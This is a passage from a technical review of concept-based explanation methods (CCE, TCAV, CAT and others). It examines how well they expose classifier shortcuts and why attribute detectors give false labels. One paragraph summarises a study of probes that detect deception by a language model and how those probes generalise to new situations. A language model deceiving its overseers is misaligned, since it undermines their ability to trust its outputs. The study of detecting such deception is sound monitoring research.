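Here $y$ is the correct class, and the loss $L$ is small when the classifier gives $y$ a high probability. The vector $\tilde{c}_i$ is the concept vector multiplied by $d_i^{\max}$, the highest score the detector gave any of its training images. A weight of 1 for "redness" therefore adds as much redness as the highest-scoring image contained. Without this scaling, the weights of different concepts would be hard to compare.

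The term with $\alpha$ is the sparsity penalty. Abid and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the penalty, and the weights of concepts that barely help stay at zero. The term with $\beta$, set to 0.01, has much less influence.

The bounds are meant to keep the explanation realistic. If $d_i(x)$ is the detector's score for the photograph, the upper bound is

$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d_i(x) > 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{d_i^{\max} - d_i(x)}{d_i^{\max}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

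CCE therefore can't add a concept that is already in the photograph, and it can add an absent one only until the detector's score reaches the highest value in the training images. The lower bound prevents CCE from removing a concept that isn't there. The printed formula for this bound appears to contain a misprint. It divides by the lowest training score, which is normally negative, and this puts the lower bound above the upper one. Dividing by $d_i^{\max}$ gives the bound that the text describes.

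The search uses gradient descent and resets any weight that leaves its bounds. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor and doesn't need the classifier's training data.

### An example with two concepts

Suppose that all the dogs in a classifier's training photographs were either in water or on a bed, and that the classifier learned to count both as signs of a dog. It now labels a photograph of a dog on a bed "cat". To keep the arithmetic short, let the internal representation have only two numbers, $b(x) = (0, 2)$, and let the classifier answer "dog" when

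$$m = b_1 + b_2 - 3$$

is positive. Here $m = -1$, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.27. The detectors' scores are $b_1 - 1$ for water and $b_2 - 1$ for bed.

| | Water | Bed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score for the photograph | −1 (absent) | 1 (present) |
| Highest score in the detector's training images | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of a weight of 1 on $m$ | +2 | +2 |
| Highest weight allowed | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 | 0 |

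Only water can be added, so $m = -1 + 2w_{\text{water}}$, and the prediction flips once the weight passes 0.5. The search continues beyond that point because raising the probability of "dog" still lowers the loss by more than the penalty adds. It stops at the bound of 1.5, where $m = 2$ and the probability is 0.88. CCE reports "+water" with a score of 1.5. Without the bounds, the search would give both concepts a weight of about 0.97 and so add a bed, even though the picture already shows the dog on one.

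The sparsity penalty excludes concepts that have little effect. If one unit of another concept raised $m$ by only 0.1, adding it to the original photograph would lower the loss by about 0.07 but increase the penalty by at least 0.1, so the concept's weight would stay at zero.

Abid and colleagues trained a real classifier on 50 photographs of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds. A simpler version of CCE, which tests each concept separately and has no bounds, gave both concepts as explanations even for photographs that already contained one of them. Adding the bounds lowered the score of the concept already present.

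The classifier in the example also relies on beds, but the bounds keep this out of the explanation "+water". A user would have to explain a mistake on a photograph without a bed to find out. The bounds also treat each concept separately. If the vectors for "sofa" and "bed" point in similar directions, adding "sofa" raises the bed score too, even when the bounds keep the weight of "bed" at zero.

### Twenty classifiers with planted shortcuts

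Abid and colleagues tested whether CCE finds the right concept by training classifiers whose shortcuts they knew. Each classifier learned to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants using 750 photographs in which one animal always appeared with the same concept, such as dogs with snow. They made 20 of these classifiers by retraining the last layer of ResNet18, a standard image network. They then ran CCE on 50 mistakes per classifier, all on photographs of the animal without the paired concept, and checked whether CCE ranked that concept in its top three.

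The planting worked, though unevenly. The classifier trained on dogs in snow recognised 76% of dogs with snow and 12% of dogs without it. For elephants, the figures were 82% with buildings and 72% without.

| Method | Shortcut in the top three | Typical rank of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a control classifier with no planted shortcut | 4% | 32.3 |
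| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| The sensitivity $S$ that TCAV uses | 0.3% | 76.5 |

The last row shows that small steps can be unreliable. CCE's one-concept version also tests each concept on its own, but takes a step as large as the concept's highest training score and finds the shortcut in 91% of cases. Abid and colleagues point out that $S$ was not designed to explain single images.

CoCoX, published in 2020, looks for *fault-lines*, the smallest sets of concepts to add or remove to change a prediction from one chosen class to another. To change a prediction from goat to sheep, it adds wool and removes the beard and horns. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to find fault-lines without a written list of concepts. The program picks out the image regions that most affect each class, groups similar regions into clusters, and treats each cluster as a concept. It uses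 concept vectors to find which clusters matter to each class, then searches for a small set that changes the prediction.

People who had seen fault-lines for 25 images scored 69% when predicting the classifier's output for new images, compared with 50% for people shown TCAV explanations and 21% for people shown no explanation. Each group had only 12 people, and Akula and colleagues had removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they found no automatic way to do it.

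The 73% for CoCoX in the table comes from a version that Abid and colleagues wrote themselves, because they found neither the algorithm in the published code nor its settings in the paper. Their version uses a different solver and doesn't give each class its own set of concepts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original CoCoX would have done.

The 4% control result is also less reassuring than it seems, because the appendix's figures for the 20 individual cases average nearly 7%. Most are zero, but CCE named "water" for 66% of the control classifier's mistakes on birds and "horse" for 50% of its mistakes on dogs. The test can't show whether these attributions are false or real. The control classifier might really rely on water, since ResNet18 had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, in which many birds are probably near water.

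The test also doesn't show that CCE found the reason for each mistake. CCE gave "building" as the explanation for every elephant mistake it explained, but the classifier also misclassified 18% of the elephants pictured with a building. So some of the mistakes on elephants without one probably had another cause. The 95% measures how often CCE finds a cue that the classifier uses in general.

The user also sees two names besides the planted one. For dogs in snow, "muzzle" and "dog" sometimes ranked above "snow", and for dogs with cars, "bus" or "truck" could rank highest. Abid and colleagues counted the top three partly because results for the top one or two were worse.

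In real training data, a class rarely appears with the same concept every time, such as dogs always in snow, so the team also varied the share of training images that contained the planted concept. CCE found the shortcut in most of the 20 cases once that share reached about 20%. It also responded to image qualities such as colour. As the researchers drained the colour from 25 photographs of green Granny Smith apples, another network became less likely to recognise them, and the CCE score for "greenness" generally rose.

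### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues then tried CCE on medical classifiers with naturally occurring faults. One classifies photographs of skin into 114 conditions with only 20% accuracy. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training data held 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate types and 24 of the darkest. CCE ranked "dark skin type" among the top three concepts to remove in 23 of 24 mistakes with dark skin.

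The imbalance in the training data makes this explanation plausible. Dark skin types account for about 6% of the images of this condition but 13% of the whole dataset. However, one of the two image counts is probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, so 24 training images should correspond to about six test images, not 24 or more. They also don't report how often CCE attributes mistakes to dark skin for conditions with more balanced data.

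In other explanations, the suggested cause of the mistake was blur, too much hair or a photograph taken from too far away. A dermatologist judged these causes plausible. Such explanations are useful to a clinic, which can retake a blurred photograph without retraining the classifier.

The X-ray classifier detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It learned from frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.903 on NIH images but fell to 0.779 on images from Stanford, which include side views. The researchers picked 150 side views that the classifier got wrong, and "lateral view" was the concept with the most negative score in every one.

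The researchers knew that the training data had no side views, and they had added "lateral view" to the bank. The result confirms that CCE can pick out a suspected cause from a list. They don't report running CCE on a classifier trained on both views. If "lateral view" also came first for that classifier, the score might only reflect that all 150 images are side views.

### Could a user recognise a wrong explanation?

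Users will likely dismiss the concept "ashcan" that CCE offered for some skin photographs, but they could take "water" to mean blisters or swelling, especially if they already suspect one of these.

Believable substitutes for a missing concept are harder to recognise. Abid and colleagues repeated all 20 tests after deleting the planted concept from the bank. Besides the sofa that stood in for a bed, the results include these:

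| Planted shortcut, deleted from the bank | Five highest-ranked concepts |
|---|---|
| Dogs with cars | bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
| Dogs in snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Bears with chairs | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Birds by water | bird, airplane, coach, sand, mountain |

Abid and colleagues conclude that the names hint at the missing concept in almost all cases. Readers who have the left column can easily see the hints. Without it, "bus, headlight, motorbike" still suggests vehicles, which is close enough to be useful. But the list for dogs in snow also has three vehicle entries, and a user would probably conclude that cars caused the mistake. The list for bears suggests a dining table, and few people would guess that the classifier was responding to chairs.

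The researchers don't report whether the substitutes corrected the predictions less well than the planted concept did, which might have served as a warning.

A doubtful user could compare the classifier's accuracy on photographs with and without the named concept, as the researchers did for the planted ones. This would expose "ashcan" but might appear to confirm "mountain". Photographs of mountains often contain snow, so the classifier would recognise more of the dogs in them. To find the error, the user would have to think of snow and then test photographs of mountains without it.

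### When users don't know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues studied this lack of knowledge in experiments. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They called a classifier reliant on a cue if adding it changed the prediction to the chosen class for more than 85% of images from other classes. They then tested three families of explanation: heatmaps, which mark important pixels; TCAV, which scores concepts; and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction.

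For heatmaps, they measured similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges cover four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant classifier's heatmap and a map of the cue alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Reliant and normal classifiers, images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
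| Reliant and normal classifiers, images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps mark a visible tag fairly well in images that have one, but they miss the blur. The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the cue and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nothing would alert this user. Yet three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two classifiers' heatmaps do differ. The table has no comparison between two normal classifiers, which would show how much of this difference is unrelated to the tag.

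The concepts for TCAV were parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge age, such as the wrist and finger joints. When the researchers added the planted cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between classifiers that relied on the cue and normal ones. One advantage of TCAV over heatmaps was that it rarely suggested a cue that the classifier didn't use.

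In the study of 200 people judging dog-breed classifiers, the researchers warned only some participants about possible planted cues. These are the median ratings of how likely people were to recommend a classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Reliant, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
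| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant classifier. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw no explanation gave both classifiers a median rating of 4, while the heatmap and TCAV groups each gave the reliant one a 3. The explanations may have made people somewhat more cautious, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using a defective classifier.

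The results for CCE and TCAV conflict less than they seem to. In the test that gave 95%, the planted concept was always in the bank, much as the tag was among the concepts when TCAV detected it. A CCE user doesn't have to suspect snow in particular, because the bank covers many possibilities, but somebody must have put "snow" in it. The test with the planted concept deleted from the bank is closer to what a user faces without warning. In that test, CCE returned lists such as "mountain, car, minibike".

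The two teams also judged success differently. Abid and colleagues counted a success when the planted concept ranked in the top three, whether or not anyone would have recognised it as a fault. They list user studies as future work. Adebayo and colleagues asked people to make a decision. They didn't test CCE, whose longer list might have helped their participants.

Discovering concepts automatically doesn't remove the difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

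### A trained judge instead of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a second network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second network on explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, then tested whether it could identify the kind of classifier from explanations of the remaining 30 of each.

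The score is the judge's accuracy, so 0.5 means guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal judge, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{clean}}, P_{\text{reliant}})$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of classifier produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The judges weren't accurate enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

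They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a square, a stripe or noise as the cue. The ranges cover the three cues:

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the judge identified classifiers that relied on the cue from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the images lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see no obvious sign of the reliance in these heatmaps. Concept explanations did worst, which Cardozo and colleagues attribute partly to such explanations containing fewer numbers than a heatmap.

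The result fits the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured on ordinary images, since both suggest that a shortcut leaves traces in the heatmaps. But the judge learned from 70 classifiers with exactly the cue it later had to detect, an advantage that a user who hasn't been warned about the shortcut doesn't have. A fairer test of unknown shortcuts would train the judge on squares and stripes and test it on noise. Even with a perfect score, the judge would detect only that a classifier has a shortcut, and a user would still need to find out what it is.

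Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. In their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching the planted cue, while an ideal explanation scored 1. Such a small gap would make the measure nearly useless, but Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two random images. The two teams probably scaled the heatmaps differently, so the criticism may not apply to the original figures.

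| | What the judge knows about the shortcut | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Abid and colleagues | Its name is one of 168 in the bank | It ranks in the top three |
| Adebayo and colleagues, no warning | Nothing | People reject the classifier |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Explanations of 70 classifiers that share it | A network detects that it exists |

### Finding the shortcut in practice

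Delzer and Bender met the same problem when they compared ways of repairing classifiers, though they didn't repeat these experiments. Most of the methods require knowing which training images contain the shortcut. To find those images without labels, Delzer and Bender used spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. A person then decides which groups reflect a shortcut.

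On four of nine datasets, including both versions of a blond-hair task in which the shortcut was the person's sex, the groups weren't good enough to use. On some others, the researchers found usable groups only after extensive tuning. They knew what to look for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same result.

The repair can make the classifier worse if the labels are poor. One method computes a concept vector for the shortcut and retrains the classifier with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity $S$. For photographs of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was size, true labels raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and size from 72.5% to 79.8%, while labels from the heatmap groups lowered it to 68.8%. On one set of artificial images, however, the same method did better with labels from the groups than with true labels, which Delzer and Bender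 attribute to having very few validation images of the rare combinations.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes a search that maps how strongly features inside an image network influence one another, then looks for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in a set of images. The search doesn't need a list of suspected biases or a person to inspect pictures. The paper gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The search does need images without the bias. If every pneumonia X-ray in the set carries the same hospital's marker, the search won't flag the marker because it occurs with the disease.

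## When the attribute label is wrong

The classifiers that CAT explains have no deliberately planted shortcut, so readers can't check its labels against a known cue and have to judge them in other ways. Some of the labels are hard to believe. The first two examples below come from natural language inference, where the possible answers are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. The last is an AG News headline.

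| Input | Edit | Prediction | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two outdoor workers conversing while on break." "people on sidewalk" | break → lawn | entailment → contradiction | −electronics |
| "The double sink is freshly polished chrome." "The sink is chrome colored" | second "chrome" → rust | entailment → contradiction | +space, −graphics, −electronics |
| "New Hummer Is Smaller, Cheaper and Less Gas Hungry" | Gas → cpu | business → sci-tech | +cryptography, −travel, −space |

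Chemmengath and colleagues explain the labels by association. They write that electronics is "often associated with the word 'break'", that rust matters in space exploration, and that chrome is connected with graphics and electronics through books or web browsers. They also think "−electronics" helps to explain why the classifier chose contradiction for the workers, when neutral seemed more likely. They do not explain the Hummer headline.

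The predictions make sense without any of these topics. People on a lawn aren't on a sidewalk, a rust-coloured sink isn't chrome-coloured, and a CPU is part of a computer. More likely, the detectors were wrong. The Hummer headline is the clearest case, because "computer" is one of CAT's 42 attributes. If the published list of labels is complete, adding "cpu" changed the cryptography score by more than 0.05 and the computer score by 0.05 or less.

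Odd labels like these are common in the paper. The 31 edits in its two tables of examples have 87 labels in total, and 28 of those are "space", "electronics" or "cryptography". "Space" appears 11 times, on texts about such things as a sink, a Croatian village and a record company. None of the 11 texts is about space, though two mention flying.

Other labels look right, such as "−guns" when "blades" replaces "weapons" in a sentence about soldiers. Even "cryptography" follows a pattern. On seven of the eight AG News headlines where it appears in the paper, the score rises when the headline moves into sci-tech or falls when it moves out. The detector may be responding to technology in general, in which case the label gives a real change the wrong name and would mislead a reader who took it literally.

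### Artefacts in the training data

A detector learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, which can include *annotation artefacts*, regularities that people leave in a dataset when they collect or label it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) documents them in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that CAT's entailment classifier learned from. Crowd workers for SNLI were given a photo caption and asked to write three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false.

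The workers found quick ways to write these sentences. For a true sentence, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a possibly true one, they added a reason or a purpose. For a false one, they often wrote "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

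A simple classifier given only the new sentence, without the caption, was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. Three stronger networks given both sentences scored between 84.7% and 86.5% overall, but only 69.4% to 72.7% on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong. Bhullar (2023), in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, found this kind of bias in ELECTRA Small, a later pretrained network. Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably remove the bias. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two classes.

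One of CAT's explanations seems to miss such a cue, since the only label it reports is "−arts". The caption is "A brown and black dog is jumping to catch a red ball", and the second sentence is about two dogs playing catch with their owner. CAT apparently inserts "not", so that the dogs are not playing catch, and the prediction changes from neutral to contradiction. Nothing in the caption contradicts the new sentence, but a classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would predict contradiction anyway.

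In another example, replacing "naps" with "photos" changes the prediction from contradiction to neutral. CAT reports "+graphics" and "−electronics", and Chemmengath and colleagues write that the graphics label makes sense and helps build trust in the model. But "sleeping" is one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, so the prediction may have changed because "naps" was removed. CAT has no attribute for sleep or negation, so it couldn't report either.

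In these two cases, the classifier may have learned the artefact. CAT's newsgroup detectors can also learn artefacts from their own data, the posts in 20 Newsgroups. These posts come with headers that give the sender and organisation, and many also contain signatures and quotations from earlier posts. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide for users of the scikit-learn software library, explains that a classifier can use these to tell the groups apart while barely identifying the topics.

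The guide trains a simple classifier on four of the groups. The classifier's ten strongest words for space include "nasa" and "moon", but also "toronto", "henry" and "edu". The guide attributes such cues to the names, addresses and universities of people who were posting at the time. Stripping the headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts lowered the classifier's F-score from 0.88 to 0.77.

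Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, found the same problem in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word "Posting", which comes from a header, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. When they removed the headers, the classifier used the names of prolific posters instead. They then tested it on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, along with a version from which people had removed many of the misleading words:

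| | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scores higher on the held-out posts because they contain the same artefacts as the training posts. High held-out accuracy for CAT's newsgroup detectors would therefore be weak evidence that they work well on headlines.

Some artefacts are easy to mistake for content. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines a classifier that separates the cryptography and electronics groups with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME picked out the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". "Sternlight" looks like the surname of someone who posted there, and Netcom was an internet provider, but the paper calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem very credible.

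It is unclear how much of this affects CAT. Chemmengath and colleagues don't say whether they removed the headers. Their paper links to scikit-learn's *fetch_20newsgroups*, a function for loading the posts, which removes nothing by default. DistilBERT, the language model behind their detectors, had already learned a lot about ordinary language, so it may depend less on headers than these simpler classifiers do. If it does depend on them, it has to classify headlines without those cues. Headlines could also contain a few misleading cues by accident. For example, one about the Toronto stock exchange might score higher for space.

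### From long posts to short headlines

Headlines are also much shorter than newsgroup posts. In the four groups that the scikit-learn guide uses, a post contains 159 different words on average, while the Kazaa headline has six. A headline therefore gives a detector trained on whole posts very little evidence, and replacing one word changes a large part of the headline.

Many of the texts that CAT explains are unrelated to any of the twenty newsgroup topics, and the detector should ideally give them low-confidence scores. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested how well a 20 Newsgroups classifier does this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They compared its highest topic score on real posts with its highest score on text from elsewhere, including two collections that CAT also uses. The real post scored higher in 87.7% of comparisons with SNLI sentences and 78.7% of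 comparisons with Yelp reviews, where guessing would give 50%. So in about one comparison in five, the classifier was more confident about the topic of a restaurant review than that of a newsgroup post.

They also found a remedy, which is to continue training with unrelated text included. The new training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big]$$

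where $x$ is a newsgroup post with topic $y$, and $x'$ is a sentence from Wikipedia. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives all twenty topics the same score on the Wikipedia sentence, which is 0.05 each. Across all the foreign collections, this raised the average from 82.7% to 97.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues used an older type of network than DistilBERT, so the size of the problem may differ for CAT, but the same remedy could be tried on its detectors.

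Detectors that read a network's internal activity have similar trouble with unfamiliar data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains detectors of deception in a language model on role-playing scenarios and tests them on different situations, such as reports of insider trading. The paper notes that detectors that do well on the kind of data they were trained on are sometimes unreliable on other data and appear to learn accidental correlations. A search found 8 to 15 directions in the model's activity on which a detector trained only on role-playing did nearly as well as one trained on the new situations. The useful information was therefore present, but ordinary training had mixed it with other information. The search needed labelled examples of the new situations.

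### When one topic falls, others rise

Because the scores of the twenty newsgroup topics probably sum to one, a fall in a single topic can add several labels at once. Suppose an edit lowers topic $i$ from $\zeta_i$ to $\zeta_i'$ and leaves the raw scores of the other topics unchanged. The reported score of every other topic $j$ becomes

$$\zeta_j' = \zeta_j\,\frac{1-\zeta_i'}{1-\zeta_i}$$

If cryptography's score falls from 0.40 to 0.10, this multiplies every other score by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. Five other topics that started at 0.12 each would then rise to 0.18. Each increase of 0.06 exceeds CAT's threshold of 0.05, so the explanation lists one removed topic and five added ones, even though the edit added nothing related to those five. No more than five topics could be listed as added, because the other topics gain 0.30 in total and each must gain more than 0.05.

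A rise in one topic can push others down in the same way. CAT's labels for the tennis headline, in which "Microsoft" replaced "Federation", fit this pattern because cryptography rose and four other topics fell. However, the politics label may come from the separate HuffPost detector. Twenty yes-or-no detectors would keep a change in one topic from shifting the others.

### Why detectors use more than their attribute

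Separate detectors trained on clean data may still rely on other cues, even when the attribute itself is easy to recognise. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under favourable conditions.

They divide a network's representation of a text into $z_p$, the numbers that depend on the attribute, and $z_m$, the numbers that don't. They assume that the representation is fixed and that $z_p$ alone is enough to separate the examples with the attribute from those without it. A "clean" detector that uses only $z_p$ would therefore make no mistakes in training. They also assume that, among the examples closest to the clean detector's boundary, $z_m$ happens to separate the two groups as well. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples,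 and the boundary passes through zero. Under these conditions, training produces the detector

$$c_p(z) = w_p \cdot z_p + w_m \cdot z_m \quad \text{with} \quad w_m \neq 0$$

so it also uses numbers that have nothing to do with the attribute. An invented example with two numbers shows why. Suppose a hockey detector learns from four posts, and posts about hockey tend to mention Canadian places:

| Post | Hockey content | Canadian places | Distance to boundary, hockey only | Distance to boundary, both |
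|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey match in Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Long report on American hockey | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Baseball in Chicago | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Canadian tax law | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both detectors classify all four posts correctly. The one that uses only hockey has a margin of 1, and the one that weights both numbers equally has a margin of 1.41, so training selects the second. Suppose a headline about a Canadian election has a hockey content of −1 and a score of 2 for Canadian places. The selected detector gives it (−1 + 2)/√2, or 0.71, and reports hockey. Adding the name of a Canadian city would also raise the hockey score.

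The proof fits CCE's detectors fairly well, since they are support vector machines, which look for the widest margin, and they were trained on a fixed layer. Training CAT's detectors probably changed the language model's own representation too, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which these conditions need not hold. One used MultiNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The main task was to recognise contradictions, and the attribute was the presence of negation words. Two others used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute. In an artificial task, the classifier had to recognise sentences containing number words, and the attribute was sentence length.

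To measure how far a classifier or detector relies on the wrong cue, they look at the examples in which the usual correlation breaks, such as contradictions without negation. They call these $S_{\min}$ and compute

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(S_{\min})}\right|$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of a clean model that doesn't use the cue. A value of 0 means that the model does as well as the clean one.

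They then tried a method that repeatedly trains a detector for an attribute and removes the direction it found from the representation. They applied it to classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute, so removing the attribute should have changed nothing. On the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The same happened on MultiNLI whenever the attribute was correlated with the main task. The detectors had relied on features that the main task needed, and the method removed those as well. On the artificial task, $\psi$ for the detectors came close to its maximum of 1 in the early rounds.

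Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one run of the artificial task, by the time the classifier's accuracy first dropped, changing the sentence length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although it hadn't used length at the start. Some researchers remove an attribute and take a drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifier used it. These experiments show that a faulty detector can cause the drop instead.

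Accuracy on the detector's own task won't reveal this fault. In the example with four posts, both detectors are perfectly accurate. *Probing the Probes* reports that every detector in the horse experiment and its 147 counterparts classified all 100 of its training images correctly, because the representation contains far more numbers than there were images. Klindt (2026) argues in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a rich enough set of features allows an accurate linear detector even if the features are random.

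### Forty-two chances of a false label

A detector that rarely misfires can still cause trouble if it is one of many. Suppose each of CAT's 42 detectors has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when its attribute hasn't changed. An explanation of an edit that changes none of the attributes then contains 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 false labels on average. If the detectors make their errors independently, the chance of at least one false label is

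$$1 - 0.95^{42} \approx 0.88$$

| False-alarm rate per detector | Average number of false labels | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.84 | 57% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 88% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 99% |

CAT's published explanations have 2.8 labels on average, so a 5% false-alarm rate in each detector could produce most of them. Chemmengath and colleagues don't report the actual rate. For an explanation to have at most a 5% chance of containing any false label, each detector could give a false alarm only about once in 800 edits.

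The twenty newsgroup scores aren't independent, because they add up to a fixed total. This doesn't change the average of 2.1, but some explanations would probably have several false labels and others none. CAT's search may also increase the number of false labels, because it favours edits that happen to trigger a detector.

### Checking the labels

The most direct check is to show people the original text and the counterfactual and ask whether the second is more about electronics, less about electronics or neither. Raters shouldn't see the classifier's predictions or the sign that CAT reported, because either would suggest an answer. They should also be asked about attributes that CAT did not report, to expose raters who find a change everywhere and to catch real changes that the detectors missed. If raters confirm 70 out of 100 randomly chosen labels, the share they would confirm among all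 labels is probably between about 61% and 79%. CAT's user studies didn't include this check.

The instructions to raters need to be written carefully. The sample answers in SNLI probably influenced what the workers wrote, and an example that links rust to spacecraft could similarly influence raters here.

Another useful comparison is with edits of the same length that don't flip the prediction, many of which CAT's search already produces and discards. If "−electronics" appeared on 12% of the edits that flip a prediction and 11% of those that don't, the label might still describe the edits correctly, but it would explain almost nothing about the flips. If "−guns" appeared on 6% and 1%, it would deserve more attention. The two groups of edits should be similar in other ways, such as which kinds of word they replace and how natural the results sound.

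Swapping words for close synonyms gives a more direct estimate of the false-alarm rate. If "sofa" becomes "couch", the topic hasn't changed, so any label is an error. Researchers could raise each detector's threshold until such errors were rare enough. Chemmengath and colleagues instead searched for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.5 by eye, as they did for the weights in their formula. Judging by eye favours thresholds that produce believable labels.

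A second detector for the same attribute, trained on different data, can catch errors that come from the first detector's training set. If two detectors each misfire 5% of the time, independently, both misfire on the same edit only 0.25% of the time. With 42 such pairs, the average number of false labels falls from 2.1 to about 0.1. But requiring both detectors to agree also misses more real changes. If each detector catches 80% of them, again independently, both catch only 64%.

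The errors won't be fully independent. Two collections of sports news may both associate hockey with Canada. Disagreement between detectors also needs interpreting. When Ramaswamy and colleagues named the same neurons using two sets of images, one neuron was labeled "runway" with one set and "airplane" with the other, which could easily be the same cue. Another was labeled "washer" and "bicycle", which looks like a real conflict.

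CAT already has two detectors each for politics and religion, so it could make this comparison without new training by showing both scores. If only one detector indicates that politics was added to a headline, the reader should know that before trusting the label.

Explaining the detectors themselves also helps. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers with no training in machine learning the words that mattered most to their newsgroup classifier, and asked them to mark those that shouldn't count. Different workers did each round, spending an average of 3.6 minutes each. After three rounds, removing the marked words had made the classifier more accurate on the web pages. The same procedure might show why the "space" detector responded to a rusty sink. For detectors of objects in photographs, *Probing the Probes* proposes checking which part of the picture produces the score, which would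 expose a horse detector that responds mostly to the grass.

How well this works depends on whether people can recognise the cue. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. Snow is easy to see, and the students had studied machine learning. A surname like "sternlight" would be harder to recognise, because a reader might take it for a technical term.

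### Dishonest detectors

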